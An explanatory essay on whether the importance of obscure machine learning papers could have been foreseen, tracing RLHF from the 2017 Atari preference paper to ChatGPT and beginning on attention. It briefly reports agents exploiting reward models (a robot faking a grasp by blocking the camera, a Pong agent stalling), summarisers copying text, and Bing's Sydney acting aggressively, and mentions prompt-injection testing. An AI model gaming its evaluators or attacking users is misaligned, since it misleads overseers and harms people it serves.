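# Obscure machine learning research that later became central to deployed AI, and whether its importance could have been foreseen

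## What it means for a paper's importance to be foreseeable

Many of the methods in today's AI systems first appeared in papers on much narrower subjects. For example, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Paul Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained a program to play Atari video games by showing people pairs of short clips of its play and asking which clip they preferred. The machine learning conference NIPS accepted the paper, although one reviewer called the method a trivial extension of earlier ones (NIPS published reviews, 2017). In November 2022 OpenAI released the chat assistant ChatGPT, which it said it had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the same basic method applied to text.

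Five other lines of work followed a similar path. Translation researchers devised attention, a way for a network to weigh the words of a sentence against one another, and it became the main component of large language models. Other researchers made image classifiers mislabel photographs by altering them too slightly for a person to notice, and the same weakness is now a security problem for deployed AI. Models that wrote out the steps of long additions preceded today's reasoning models, and a network that predicted the text of product reviews preceded the GPT models. A 2015 paper on a process called diffusion preceded the popular image generators. Whether anyone could have foreseen the importance of this work depends on what exactly they would have had to foresee, and on which documents one trusts.

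### Machine learning in outline

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A computer, rather than a programmer, sets the weights during training. It runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the network may also do well on examples that weren't used in training.

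A language model is a network, or some simpler statistical program, that assigns probabilities to text. It treats the probability of a sentence as a product, in which each word's probability depends on the words before it:

p(w₁, w₂, …, w_T) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

The task is therefore to predict the next word. A model that can do this can also write, by picking a likely word, adding it to the text and predicting again. For decades engineers estimated the probability of each possible next word by counting short runs of words (n-grams), so the model could use only the last few words. Counting longer runs didn't help, because most of them never occur in any collection of text. *A History of Large Language Models*, an October 2025 essay, traces the alternative to a 2003 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who represented each word as a list of numbers and let a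 neural network learn the lists. Words with similar roles end up with similar lists, so what the network learns from a sentence about a dog carries over to the same sentence about a cat.

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it, rather than copying correct answers. In an Atari game, the score serves as the reward. Most things people want done have no score, so Christiano and colleagues used a second network to supply the reward. This network, called a reward model, learns from human judgments to predict what people will prefer.

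Researchers compare methods using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring. The most famous example is the 2012 ImageNet competition in labelling photographs. A neural network called AlexNet was allowed five guesses per image and missed the right label on 15.3% of them, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. This result persuaded many researchers to take neural networks seriously. A paper is less likely to be noticed if its benefit doesn't show up on any existing benchmark.

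Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. Under the handbook of NeurIPS (2026), formerly called NIPS, authors submit without their names, anonymous reviewers write assessments, the authors reply, and more senior researchers called area chairs make the initial decisions. The conference then publishes the reviews of every accepted paper. According to NIPS's opening remarks (2017), 2,093 reviewers handled 3,240 submissions in the year of the Atari paper, and the conference accepted 679 (21%). ICLR (2026), another of the main conferences, received 19,525 submissions for its 2026 meeting and accepted 5,355.

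### Obscure papers, central techniques

An "obscure" paper can be one that few people noticed, one whose subject was so narrow that nobody outside it had a reason to look, or one that was well known inside one specialty and unknown beyond it. The Atari paper did not go unnoticed, since it passed a selection process that rejected four in five submissions, but its subject was narrow and its readers were specialists. Attention drew keen interest from translation researchers almost at once, while the 2015 diffusion paper took years to draw similar interest.

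A technique or concern is "central to deployed AI" if engineers use it in widely used systems, or if it is one of the main problems they face in running those systems. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) describes an example of each. The company engages workers who help improve its models through "preference selection", which is closely related to the choice between two Atari clips. It also tests how well the models resist prompt injection, an attack in which somebody plants instructions in material that the model will read, with separate tests for coding, computer use and web browsing.

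Centrality comes in degrees too. A deployed system seldom uses an old paper's method unchanged, and more often uses a later method derived from it. OpenAI, for instance, traced ChatGPT's training to its earlier model InstructGPT, which was itself several steps removed from the 2017 paper's work on Atari games. Someone who recognised that paper's promise would still have had to guess all of those steps.

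### Problem, method, and place and time

Asking whether a paper's importance was foreseeable combines three questions with different answers: whether one could have foreseen that the problem would matter, that engineers would adopt this method over the alternatives, and where and when they would use it.

A reader of Bengio's 2003 paper could have been right about the problem and the method and still have expected success a decade too early. The problem was an old one, since translation and speech recognition already depended on language models. The method turned out to be right, and according to the essay it is conceptually the same as today's models. But in 2010, in a passage the essay quotes, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues doubted whether the field had made any significant progress over simple n-grams. In 2012 Andriy Mnih and Yee Whye Teh wrote that neural language models performed better,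 but that few people used them because training took weeks even on moderately sized datasets.

In the Atari paper, Christiano and colleagues began with the problem that many tasks have goals that are complex or hard to specify, so a system that pursues a crude substitute may achieve it without doing what the person wants. Their example uses were a robot that cleans a table and one that scrambles an egg. They wrote that others had considered the basic approach before and that their contribution was to make it work at a larger scale. The reviewer who saw little new in the method was therefore close to their own account and may have been right, but a method's novelty is a poor guide to whether engineers will one day need it.

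Of the three questions, the one about the problem is the easiest to answer correctly and the least informative. Anyone could have said in 2017 that human goals are hard to write down, but that was an equally good reason to pick any of dozens of competing papers. A forecast of the method narrows them to a few. A forecast of place and time is the one a company or a regulator would want, but it depends on things outside the paper, such as the price of computing and whether there is a product to put the method in.

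*BackTrend* (2026), which tests how well early signs of later AI topics can be recovered from the literature, makes a related distinction between precursors in the "problem space" and those in the "solution space". The team took 25 topics that had matured and identified 66 early signs of them, using publication frequency from 2019 to 2024 and the judgment of its researchers. They worked backwards because a true forecasting test would have taken years. This approach is reasonable, but it starts from topics known to have succeeded, so it leaves out early signs that led nowhere.

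### Foreseeable, foreseen and guessed

A paper's importance was foreseeable if the evidence available at the time would have led a careful, informed person to consider the paper much more likely to become important than comparable papers. Whether anyone actually foresaw its importance is a separate question. The evidence may have been sufficient without anyone putting it together, or someone may have predicted the paper's importance without good grounds and been lucky.

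A correct prediction could well be luck when so many people record their opinions. Reviewers for NIPS 2017 wrote 9,747 reviews. If one in twenty predicted great influence, that would make nearly 500 predictions, and some would come true whatever the reviewers knew. The main evidence that a prediction was foresight rather than a guess is the reason given and how well it matches what later happened. The number of other papers the same person praised in the same terms also matters.

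In January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, a reader of the Atari paper posted a note under the paper's own title, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2021). The reader had at first skipped the paper because relying on human feedback looked like a step back from machines that learn by themselves. In the note, the reader called it "a big deal, although it's easy to underestimate", because fixed rewards will have to give way to rewards that keep updating in cooperation with people. This is a small example of reasoned foresight about the problem and, more loosely, about the method. But the reader's initial decision to skip the paper suggests that its importance was not easy to foresee, even for someone interested in the subject.

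### Which evidence deserves most weight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning it than one would have beforehand. Psychologists have demonstrated it in experiments, and it is the main reason to prefer documents written before the outcome to those written after.

Peer reviews are the first place to look for evidence that a paper's importance was foreseeable, because reviewers wrote anonymously, without knowing what would happen, and had nothing to gain from the paper's later fame. Conferences have also asked reviewers fairly directly about importance. According to *The review process for NIPS 2016*, reviewers that year scored "potential impact or usefulness" separately from technical quality, novelty and clarity, on a scale whose top mark was meant for one submission in a thousand. NeurIPS's current guidelines have reviewers consider whether other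 researchers or practitioners are likely to use the ideas or build on them. Use by practitioners is close to deployment, though a reviewer can answer yes without having any product in mind.

One weakness of reviews is that reviewers may know whose paper they are reading. At NIPS 2017 the acceptance rate was 15% for papers that had not been posted online in advance, 25% for papers that had been posted but that the reviewers had not seen, and 35% for posted papers that the reviewers had seen. The organisers noted that many hypotheses fit these figures. Reviewers may be swayed by famous names, or authors may post their best work early and good work may be read more widely. Either way, a favourable review is not a fully independent reading of the text.

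The next kind of evidence is what the authors wrote about their aims. They knew the work better than anyone, but they also had to persuade reviewers to accept it, and authors tend to promise a lot in introductions. A specific statement, such as that a method will help where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it, deserves more credit than a general hope of wide application.

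Dated forecasts and committed resources are also evidence of foresight. A dated forecast shows what someone expected at the time, provided the text has not changed since. Money, staff and computing time are harder to commit than words, so a laboratory that assigns a team to an idea for two years shows that it expects something from the work. That expectation may concern something other than the idea's importance, such as a publication or a rival's next move.

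Recollections rank last as evidence, and some research supports placing them there. Golden (1992), in *The past is the past or is it*, asked chief executives to report their firms' current strategy, and two years later asked them what the strategy had been at the earlier date. Of the later accounts, 58% disagreed with the earlier reports. Golden found that the errors seemed systematic and suggested faulty memory or a wish to look good as possible causes. Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997), in *Retrospective reports in organizational research*, re-examined the study and concluded, less critically, that such reports are usable if the measure that produces them is reliable enough. Neither paper deals with scientists, but a researcher who recalls the origins of a famous technique does so after much longer than two years and with more reputation at stake, so the 1997 conclusion is only slightly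 reassuring. Recollections remain useful for facts that no document recorded, such as who talked to whom.

Reading old documents also corrects mistaken ideas about what informed people took for granted. In January 2011, Stephen O'Hara and Bruce Draper accurately described hand-designed image features as the approach that was setting new performance standards, in another passage that *A History of Large Language Models* quotes. AlexNet overturned that approach less than two years later, and it is now easy to forget that hand-designed features were once the sensible choice.

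Language models have a similar difficulty when researchers ask them to identify important papers, because their training text shows which papers later became famous. *SciImpact* (2026), which tests this ability, warns that it does not purely measure forecasting, because award-winning and highly cited work may already be familiar to the models.

### Citations, awards and use in products

The usual measure of a paper's importance is the number of later papers that cite it. *The scientific influence of nations on global scientific and technological development* (2017) points out that these citations show how relevant a result is to researchers but leave out its influence elsewhere. Aksnes, Langfeldt and Wouters (2019), in *Citations, citation indicators, and research quality*, concluded that citations reflect scientific impact and relevance, with important limitations, and that there is no evidence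 that they reflect a work's value to society.

Patents can be used to estimate how closely a paper's scientific influence is related to its practical influence, because they list the papers that applicants or patent examiners thought relevant. Ke (2018), in *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research*, matched US patents to 919,222 biomedical papers, about 4% of those in his database, and compared each paper's citations from patents with its citations from other papers. The rank correlation was 0.228, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order in both lists. The papers most cited by patents were seldom among those most cited by other papers, and 6,166 papers were cited by patents but not by any papers. For most papers, the patent citations also came later, by a median of six years. Early citations from other papers would therefore have been a weak signal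 of practical importance, and often available years before there was any use to observe.

Patents matter a great deal in biomedicine. Machine learning methods often spread through freely available papers and code, so patents probably trace them less well. Patent citations are also indirect evidence. *Discoverability matters* (2026) notes that counting them cannot distinguish a paper that an inventor built on from one that is merely listed.

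Awards have a similar limit, and another is that committees give most of them early. The program chairs of NIPS 2017 chose three best papers: one on games with hidden information, one on a statistical test of how well a model fits data, and one on a technique for more reliable training. The conference's test-of-time award went to a 2007 paper, which had had ten years to show its value, though mainly to other researchers. The Atari paper was not among the four. The most direct evidence that a product uses a method is the developer's account of how it built the product, like OpenAI's short statement about ChatGPT, but companies publish such accounts only when they choose to.

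## Human comparisons of Atari play and the training of chat assistants

Christiano and colleagues wanted to train programs on tasks that a person can judge but can't easily demonstrate or score, such as a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. Almost anyone can tell which of two attempts looks more like a backflip. But nobody can show such a robot how to move its joints, and writing a formula that rewards only a backflip takes some skill.

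A reinforcement learning program may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and paying someone to watch the robot the whole time and reward each good move would cost far too much. The team therefore asked people to judge a small sample of the behaviour and trained a reward model to predict their judgments on the rest.

### From two clips to a reward

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* describes a training loop. A program, called the agent, acts in a game or simulation. The system shows a person two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and the person chooses the better one, calls a tie or declines to compare them. A reward model, trained on all the answers so far, predicts a numerical reward for each moment of play. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the agent to collect more of this predicted reward, which produces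 new behaviour to compare. These steps run in parallel, so the agent keeps practising while the person decides.

The person never gives a number, so the reward model has to turn its own numbers into a prediction of the person's choice. If R₁ is the predicted reward added up over clip 1, and R₂ is the same sum for clip 2, then the model's estimate is:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

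If R₁ = 2 and R₂ = 1, then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, so the model gives clip 1 a 0.73 chance of being the person's choice. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the person picks clip 1 and 1.31 if they pick clip 2, so a surprising answer changes the model more. The probability depends only on the difference between the sums, so sums of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73. The formula is a version of one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for calculating scores from paired comparisons.

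The team assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 0.73 in the example to about 0.71 and keeps the model from treating a mistaken answer as strong evidence. They also trained several reward models on different samples of the answers, averaged their outputs, and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. Choosing pairs this way was meant to make each question more informative, but on some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random.

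"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons because people gave more consistent answers when comparing clips than when scoring them. On the robot tasks, a reward model that learned from comparisons also worked much better than one that learned from scores. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

### Backflips, Enduro and Qbert

The team tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each had a true score, which the team hid from the agent and used afterwards to measure its performance. On the robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the true score. When a program supplied 1,400 comparisons based on that score, the agent did slightly better than one that received the score directly. The team suggested that the learned reward also gives credit for behaviour that usually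 comes before success, and so guides the agent earlier.

Each Atari game took 5,500 human comparisons, and the results were uneven. In Enduro, a driving game, the standard algorithm used as a baseline rarely passed another car by chance, so it had little to learn from. People rewarded any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their comparisons did better. In Qbert, the agent never got beyond the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. In Space Invaders and Breakout, agents trained on program-generated comparisons improved a great deal but didn't match ordinary reinforcement learning. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the work, however, listed Qbert and Breakout as games where the system "failed to work at all". Each result with human feedback came from a single run, so some of the differences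 between games may be luck.

The method in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* needed little human time. Contractors typically took three to five seconds per comparison, and the experiments with human feedback each used between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The paper says that people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions, while the abstract in the online proceedings gives about 0.1%.

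The backflip was the best demonstration, because it had no existing score to recover. It took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, during which the robot practiced for about 70 simulated hours. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, and it produced a much less elegant backflip. The researchers supplied the comparisons for the backflip themselves, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how well an outsider could have taught it.

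Both announcements also reported agents that exploited the reward model or the person. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be holding it. In Pong, when people gave feedback only early in training, the agent sometimes learned to keep the ball in play indefinitely instead of trying to win. Someone reading these examples in 2017 could have predicted that a system trained to please its judges might learn to look good to them instead of doing the task well, a problem chat assistants later had.

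### Earlier work and the three reviews

Most of the method already existed. Christiano and colleagues cited ten papers, published between 2011 and 2016, on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings alone. Knox and Stone's system, TAMER, learned a reward from the ratings of a person watching the agent, but on tasks that an agent could learn far more quickly. In 2012 and 2014, Akrour and colleagues used the same basic approach as the Atari paper, except that people compared whole runs instead of short clips, which would have taken roughly ten times as much human time per comparison. Wilson and colleagues used short clips in 2012, but they assumed that the reward had a simple mathematical form and never tested their method with real human answers.

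A reader of these papers in 2012 could have correctly predicted that machines would one day learn complicated behaviour from human comparisons. But there was little reason to favour one of the papers over the others, and there was not yet a way to train an agent on anything as complicated as an Atari game from its screen. Deep reinforcement learning made that possible, and Mnih and colleagues applied it to the same seven games in 2013. Christiano and colleagues added evidence that the older idea still worked with these more powerful algorithms, using a practical amount of human feedback.

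The NIPS reviewers disagreed about the value of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. In the published reviews, the first reviewer wanted to accept it because the problem was important, the approach interesting and the experiments well conducted, and expected it to "get a lot of attention from the community". This reviewer also asked how closely the learned reward matched the true one, and thought the answer would matter for extending the work to other domains.

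The second reviewer, who called the method a trivial extension, wrote only three sentences and saw no major difficulties in the work. The third found the paper clear and technically sound but "rather incremental", and hesitated to accept it because it was so similar to earlier work, such as a 2016 paper by Wirth, and might add only a neural network and harder test problems. This reviewer also found it suspicious that comparisons generated from the true score could work better than the score itself, and wanted a more rigorous analysis.

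Only the first reviewer made a prediction about the paper's influence. The prediction was correct, but it concerned the attention of other researchers, and none of the three reviewers mentioned language, chat or any product. The first reviewer's question about the reward model was arguably more perceptive, since the quality of the reward model turned out to be the main difficulty when the method moved to text. If the other two made a mistake, it was to treat a demonstration at larger scale as a minor contribution. The papers that later took the method from Atari to ChatGPT also largely applied a known procedure to larger models with better data, and a reviewer with the same standards could have called each of them incremental.

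### What the authors expected in 2017

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" gives its aim as the safety of future AI systems. It links the method to concerns about a mismatch between human values and the objectives of reinforcement learning systems, and ends with the hope that powerful systems could serve "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals". OpenAI presented the work as a product of its safety team and a step towards building safe AI. The paper doesn't mention language models, and its only examples of practical tasks are household chores for robots.

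The most specific forecast came from Dario Amodei, a co-author, in an interview for The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017). He said that the results so far covered only very simple environments, but that the method could be useful where a reward is hard to quantify, such as in driving, organising events, writing or providing tech support. People now use chat assistants for writing and tech support, and his reason applies there, since nobody has a formula for good writing. He correctly foresaw the type of task, but not a particular product. Two of his four examples were things that a chat assistant doesn't do or does only in part, and he gave no dates.

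In 2017, Amodei also suggested that people might convey more feedback in less time by using words, and Leike and colleagues proposed a natural language interface for the same purpose. Both treated language as a way to train agents for other tasks. The method later became famous for training chat assistants, whose whole behaviour consists of text.

The reader who posted a note on *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* in January 2021 came closer to the eventual design. The reader worried that a thousand comparisons per task was still a lot, but pointed out that the agents had started from nothing. The reader expected agents to learn faster if they were first trained on general knowledge of the world, and thought people might later give feedback through conversation. InstructGPT, which OpenAI described a year later, started from a model with broad prior training. But OpenAI had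 published two papers combining such models with human comparisons before the note was posted, so the reader may have been well read more than foresighted.

### From Atari to text

*A Tiny History of RLHF*, a chapter of a textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, published by Manning, divides the method's history into three periods. Work in the first, up to 2018, was mostly about agents in games and simulations, and some of the most influential had applications quite unlike those of today's language models. In the second, from 2019 to 2022, researchers applied the method to language models. The third began with ChatGPT.

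*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) started the second period, using a 774-million-weight version of GPT-2, one of OpenAI's early language models. People picked the best of four possible continuations of a text instead of comparing two clips. The team trained a reward model on these choices, with the same kind of formula extended to four options, and then used reinforcement learning to make the language model write text that the reward model scored highly.

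Text presented a difficulty that Atari did not. A language model that cares only about the predicted reward soon finds strings of nonsense that happen to score well. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the reply's probability under the model being trained, ρ(y|x) is its probability under the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a reply ten times more likely than it was originally, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with β = 0.1 the reply loses 0.23 points. When the team removed the penalty, the model produced gibberish.

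With 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the new model's text to the original model's in 88% of cases when the aim was to sound positive and in 86% when it was to be vividly descriptive. Summarisation went less well, because the model learned to copy whole sentences from the source. After 60,000 comparisons, people preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to those written by humans 96% of the time, but they slightly preferred an even simpler method that copied the first three sentences. The researchers had told the workers to penalise inaccuracy but had given no instructions about copying. Some workers apparently used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate, so the model was again rewarded for behaviour the researchers didn't want.

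In their conclusion, Ziegler and colleagues singled out dialogue as a particularly relevant use of the method, because it is hard to define the goal of a conversation without the person taking part in it. They wanted to continue the work both to make language models more capable and to help with methods for supervising more advanced AI. This was in September 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. Two years earlier, dialogue had been one item in a list of possible uses. Outsiders had less reason than the researchers to be convinced that the method would matter there, since the paper described its own results as mixed.

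In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to summarization and focused on data quality. They collected comparisons in large batches, gave the workers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked how often they agreed with the researchers, which was 77% of the time. The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons. People preferred summaries by a model with 1.3 billion weights trained on comparisons to the original human summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. The models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries, which explained part of their advantage, but after correcting for length, people still preferred the larger of these models' summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time.

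That result had obvious commercial implications. If human comparisons could improve a model more than a tenfold increase in size, they were a cheap way to improve it. "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" stressed other implications, and said the work was partly motivated by longer-term concerns about AI systems that don't do what people want. It described a summarising model's mistakes as low-risk and easy to spot, but said those of more powerful systems would probably be harder to notice.

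### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to almost anything that OpenAI's customers asked for. They started with GPT-3, which wrote fluently but often ignored instructions. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good replies, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them from about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 comparisons, so about 33,000 prompts produced a lot of data. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons, then used reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts, with the same kind of penalty against drifting too far.

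In comparisons with GPT-3, people preferred the replies of the resulting model, InstructGPT, 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion weights. They even preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks that called for using only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. Contractors who had not helped train the model had similar preferences, which is some evidence that it hadn't simply learned the tastes of the 40 who had.

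The benefit would have been hard to see on the benchmarks of the time. Most public tests of language models used tasks with easily scored answers, such as classifying a text or answering a factual question. Such tasks made up only about 18% of customers' use of the models, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%. The first versions of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests, and the team had to mix ordinary text prediction back into the training to limit the decline. A forecaster who followed only benchmark scores could easily have concluded that the method made models slightly worse.

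OpenAI then used the same approach for ChatGPT, with conversations in place of single instructions. Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, an explanation for developers, reported that several organisations had successfully trained language models this way, and mentioned DeepMind's Sparrow model.

### Preference training beside rewards that a program can check

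Later developers kept the human comparisons and sometimes dropped the reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) noted that reinforcement learning on large language models was still a major practical challenge and introduced a way to do without it. The trick relies on a fact that Ziegler and colleagues had already used in 2019. For a given reward r and penalty β, the best possible model gives each reply a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). One can turn this around and calculate the reward from the probabilities:

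r(x, y) = β × log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + a constant that depends only on the prompt

When this goes into the formula for comparing two replies to the same prompt, the constant cancels out. The formula then predicts the person's choice using only the language model's own probabilities, so developers can train the model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. This method keeps the Atari paper's formula for comparing two options but drops the reinforcement learning named in the paper's title.

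Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls RLHF an important "technical and storytelling tool" for deploying the latest systems. Developers now also use reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, such as a number or code that must pass tests, and this is the main way they train reasoning models. A checking program costs less than a person and can run continuously, but it can't determine which of two correct explanations is clearer or whether a reply to a distressed user is tactful. Developers still need human or model judgment for qualities like these. Anthropic's use of "preference selection" in 2026 indicates that human choices between outputs still help improve the most capable models.

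### Christiano's account in 2023

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published on 25 January 2023, about two months after the release of ChatGPT, Christiano (2023) explained why he had worked on the method between 2017 and 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to make advanced AI do what people want was to train it to act in ways that humans, perhaps with help from AI, judge highly. He expected simple versions of this to fail eventually, because people can't evaluate everything a powerful system does. He was mainly interested in how to fix such failures, for instance by having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. But the fixes depended on the same components as the simple versions, and according to Christiano, most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 considered training on expensive human judgments impractical. He wanted to show that it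 could be done so that they would take the harder problems seriously.

He also admitted that his timing had been about 2.5 times too optimistic. After the Atari work, he had planned to finish a version with language models in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of one of the more ambitious methods around the end of that year. A first attempt in mid-2017, with an older type of language model, didn't look promising enough to scale up. In the comments under the post, he said his big miscalculation was expecting methods such as debate to start working in interesting ways with a medium-sized version of GPT-3, which was wrong by about two orders of magnitude.

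Parts of this account agree with documents from the time. Both the 2017 paper and OpenAI's announcement mention the concern about safety, so he didn't invent it after the method became famous. The paper also treats the cost of human feedback as the main obstacle and says the amount of feedback must fall by several orders of magnitude, which fits his memory of what other researchers thought. He recalled that he considered using only artificial feedback until Amodei, his manager, persuaded him to use real people, and the paper includes experiments with both.

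His recollection of the schedule roughly matches the publication dates. If the plan dates from the release of the Atari paper in June 2017, finishing by mid-2018 would have taken about a year. The paper by Ziegler and colleagues appeared 27 months after the Atari paper, a little over twice as long.

Nothing in the 2017 text supports the claim that language models were the intended next step. Christiano made much the same claim in a 2023 interview with TIME, recalling that the work on language models began around or slightly before the training of GPT-1, but this is the same person remembering the same events. Other evidence makes the claim plausible. He recalled that Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017, believed that language was the most important area to study, and started a larger team to work on it in 2018. Irving is listed last on the 2019 paper. If the recollection is accurate,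 OpenAI committed people to the idea well before there was a product to justify it, which is better evidence of foresight than anything in the Atari paper. However, the work was meant to prepare for more advanced AI, and nobody seems to have been planning a chat product.

### Would others have done it anyway?

Christiano argued in the same post that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that others would certainly have developed the method once it became more valuable. He was mainly answering people who thought the work had sped up AI development dangerously, but his argument is also relevant to judging how important the 2017 paper was.

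A commenter strongly disagreed, regarding RLHF as practically the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The commenter estimated that ChatGPT affected AI development about as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have. The commenter also found it odd, if the method was bound to appear, that no other laboratory focused on building more capable AI had set up its own RLHF system, apart from Anthropic, many of whose staff had come from OpenAI.

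Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant anyone could easily use, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He also thought John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good without the earlier work. The critic didn't accept Schulman as an independent example, since Schulman was also at OpenAI and interested in safety.

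The InstructGPT experiments provide some evidence on whether imitation would have been enough. Ouyang and colleagues compared the final model with one of the same size that had only imitated the contractors' examples, and people preferred the final model's answers about 73% of the time. "Nearly as well" therefore seems to overstate how well imitation worked, at least with the data OpenAI had. But the 73% figure doesn't measure how much better those answers were, and the imitating model was clearly better than GPT-3, so it might have been good enough for a popular product.

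The commenters later saw an apparent natural experiment in Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft released for its Bing search engine in early 2023. Sydney sometimes behaved aggressively towards users. The critic believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and took its behaviour as a sign that imitation alone couldn't produce a viable product. Another commenter thought Microsoft had just trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. Neither knew how Microsoft had trained it, so the case is weak evidence for either view.

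The research literature provides better evidence that others were heading in the same direction. Ziegler and colleagues cited a paper from the same year in which Böhm and colleagues had also learned a reward from human ratings of summaries and used it to train a model. They also cited work from 2018 and 2019 that used human feedback to train translation and dialogue systems. These groups used smaller models, and the literature doesn't show that any of them would have reached a general assistant by 2022. But it makes it quite credible that, as Christiano believes, somebody would have got there eventually.

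If he is right, the method was easier to foresee than the importance of the Atari paper. Someone in 2017 could have correctly predicted that language systems would learn from human judgments without knowing which group would succeed. To single out the paper by Christiano and colleagues, that person would also have had to know, before GPT-1 existed, that the researchers' employer would soon train some of the largest language models in the world.

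## Attention in translation models and the Transformer

The language models that OpenAI trained on human comparisons were Transformers, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. The Transformer's main operation is attention, which Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2014 as an addition to a translation network. Attention was at first a remedy for one weakness of an existing design, but it made up nearly all of the Transformer, so readers of the two papers had very different grounds for forecasting its importance. Turing Post's *What Is the Attention Mechanism?* quotes a December 2024 remark by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that the 2017 paper gets about a hundred times more notice than the 2014 one.

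### A whole sentence in one vector

In 2014, standard translation software was phrase-based. Systems such as the open-source package Moses combined many small components that engineers tuned separately. Several groups had just begun to replace these components with two neural networks. The first, the encoder, turns the source sentence into numbers, and the second, the decoder, turns those numbers into a sentence in the other language.

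Both were usually recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. After each word, the network updates a list of numbers called the hidden state:

hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is word t and hₜ₋₁ is the state after the previous word. In the simplest version, the decoder received only the encoder's final state, a fixed-length list of numbers (a vector). The list might hold 1,000 numbers whether the sentence had five words or fifty. Bengio told Turing Post that translating a book this way would be like reading all of it in French and then writing the English version from memory.

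Earlier in 2014, Cho and colleagues had reported that translation quality fell quickly as sentences got longer, and that the most obvious explanation was the vector's limited capacity (quoted in *A History of Large Language Models*). The problem was therefore documented before anyone proposed attention as the solution. It was less clear that neural networks suited language at all. In May 2014 Edward Grefenstette, a researcher in the same field, commented that deep learning worked well for vision and speech but that the case for it in language "hasn't been fully made".

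### Scoring, weighting and averaging

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a separate vector for every source word. Their encoder ran through the sentence once forwards and once backwards, so that each vector reflected a word together with its surroundings on both sides. Before the decoder produced each word of the translation, a small additional network compared the decoder's current state with every source vector and gave each one a score. A function called softmax then turned the scores into weights:

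αⱼ = exp(eⱼ) / (exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + … + exp(eₙ))

In this formula eⱼ is the score of source word j and αⱼ is its weight. The weights are all positive and add up to 1. The decoder received the weighted average of the source vectors:

c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

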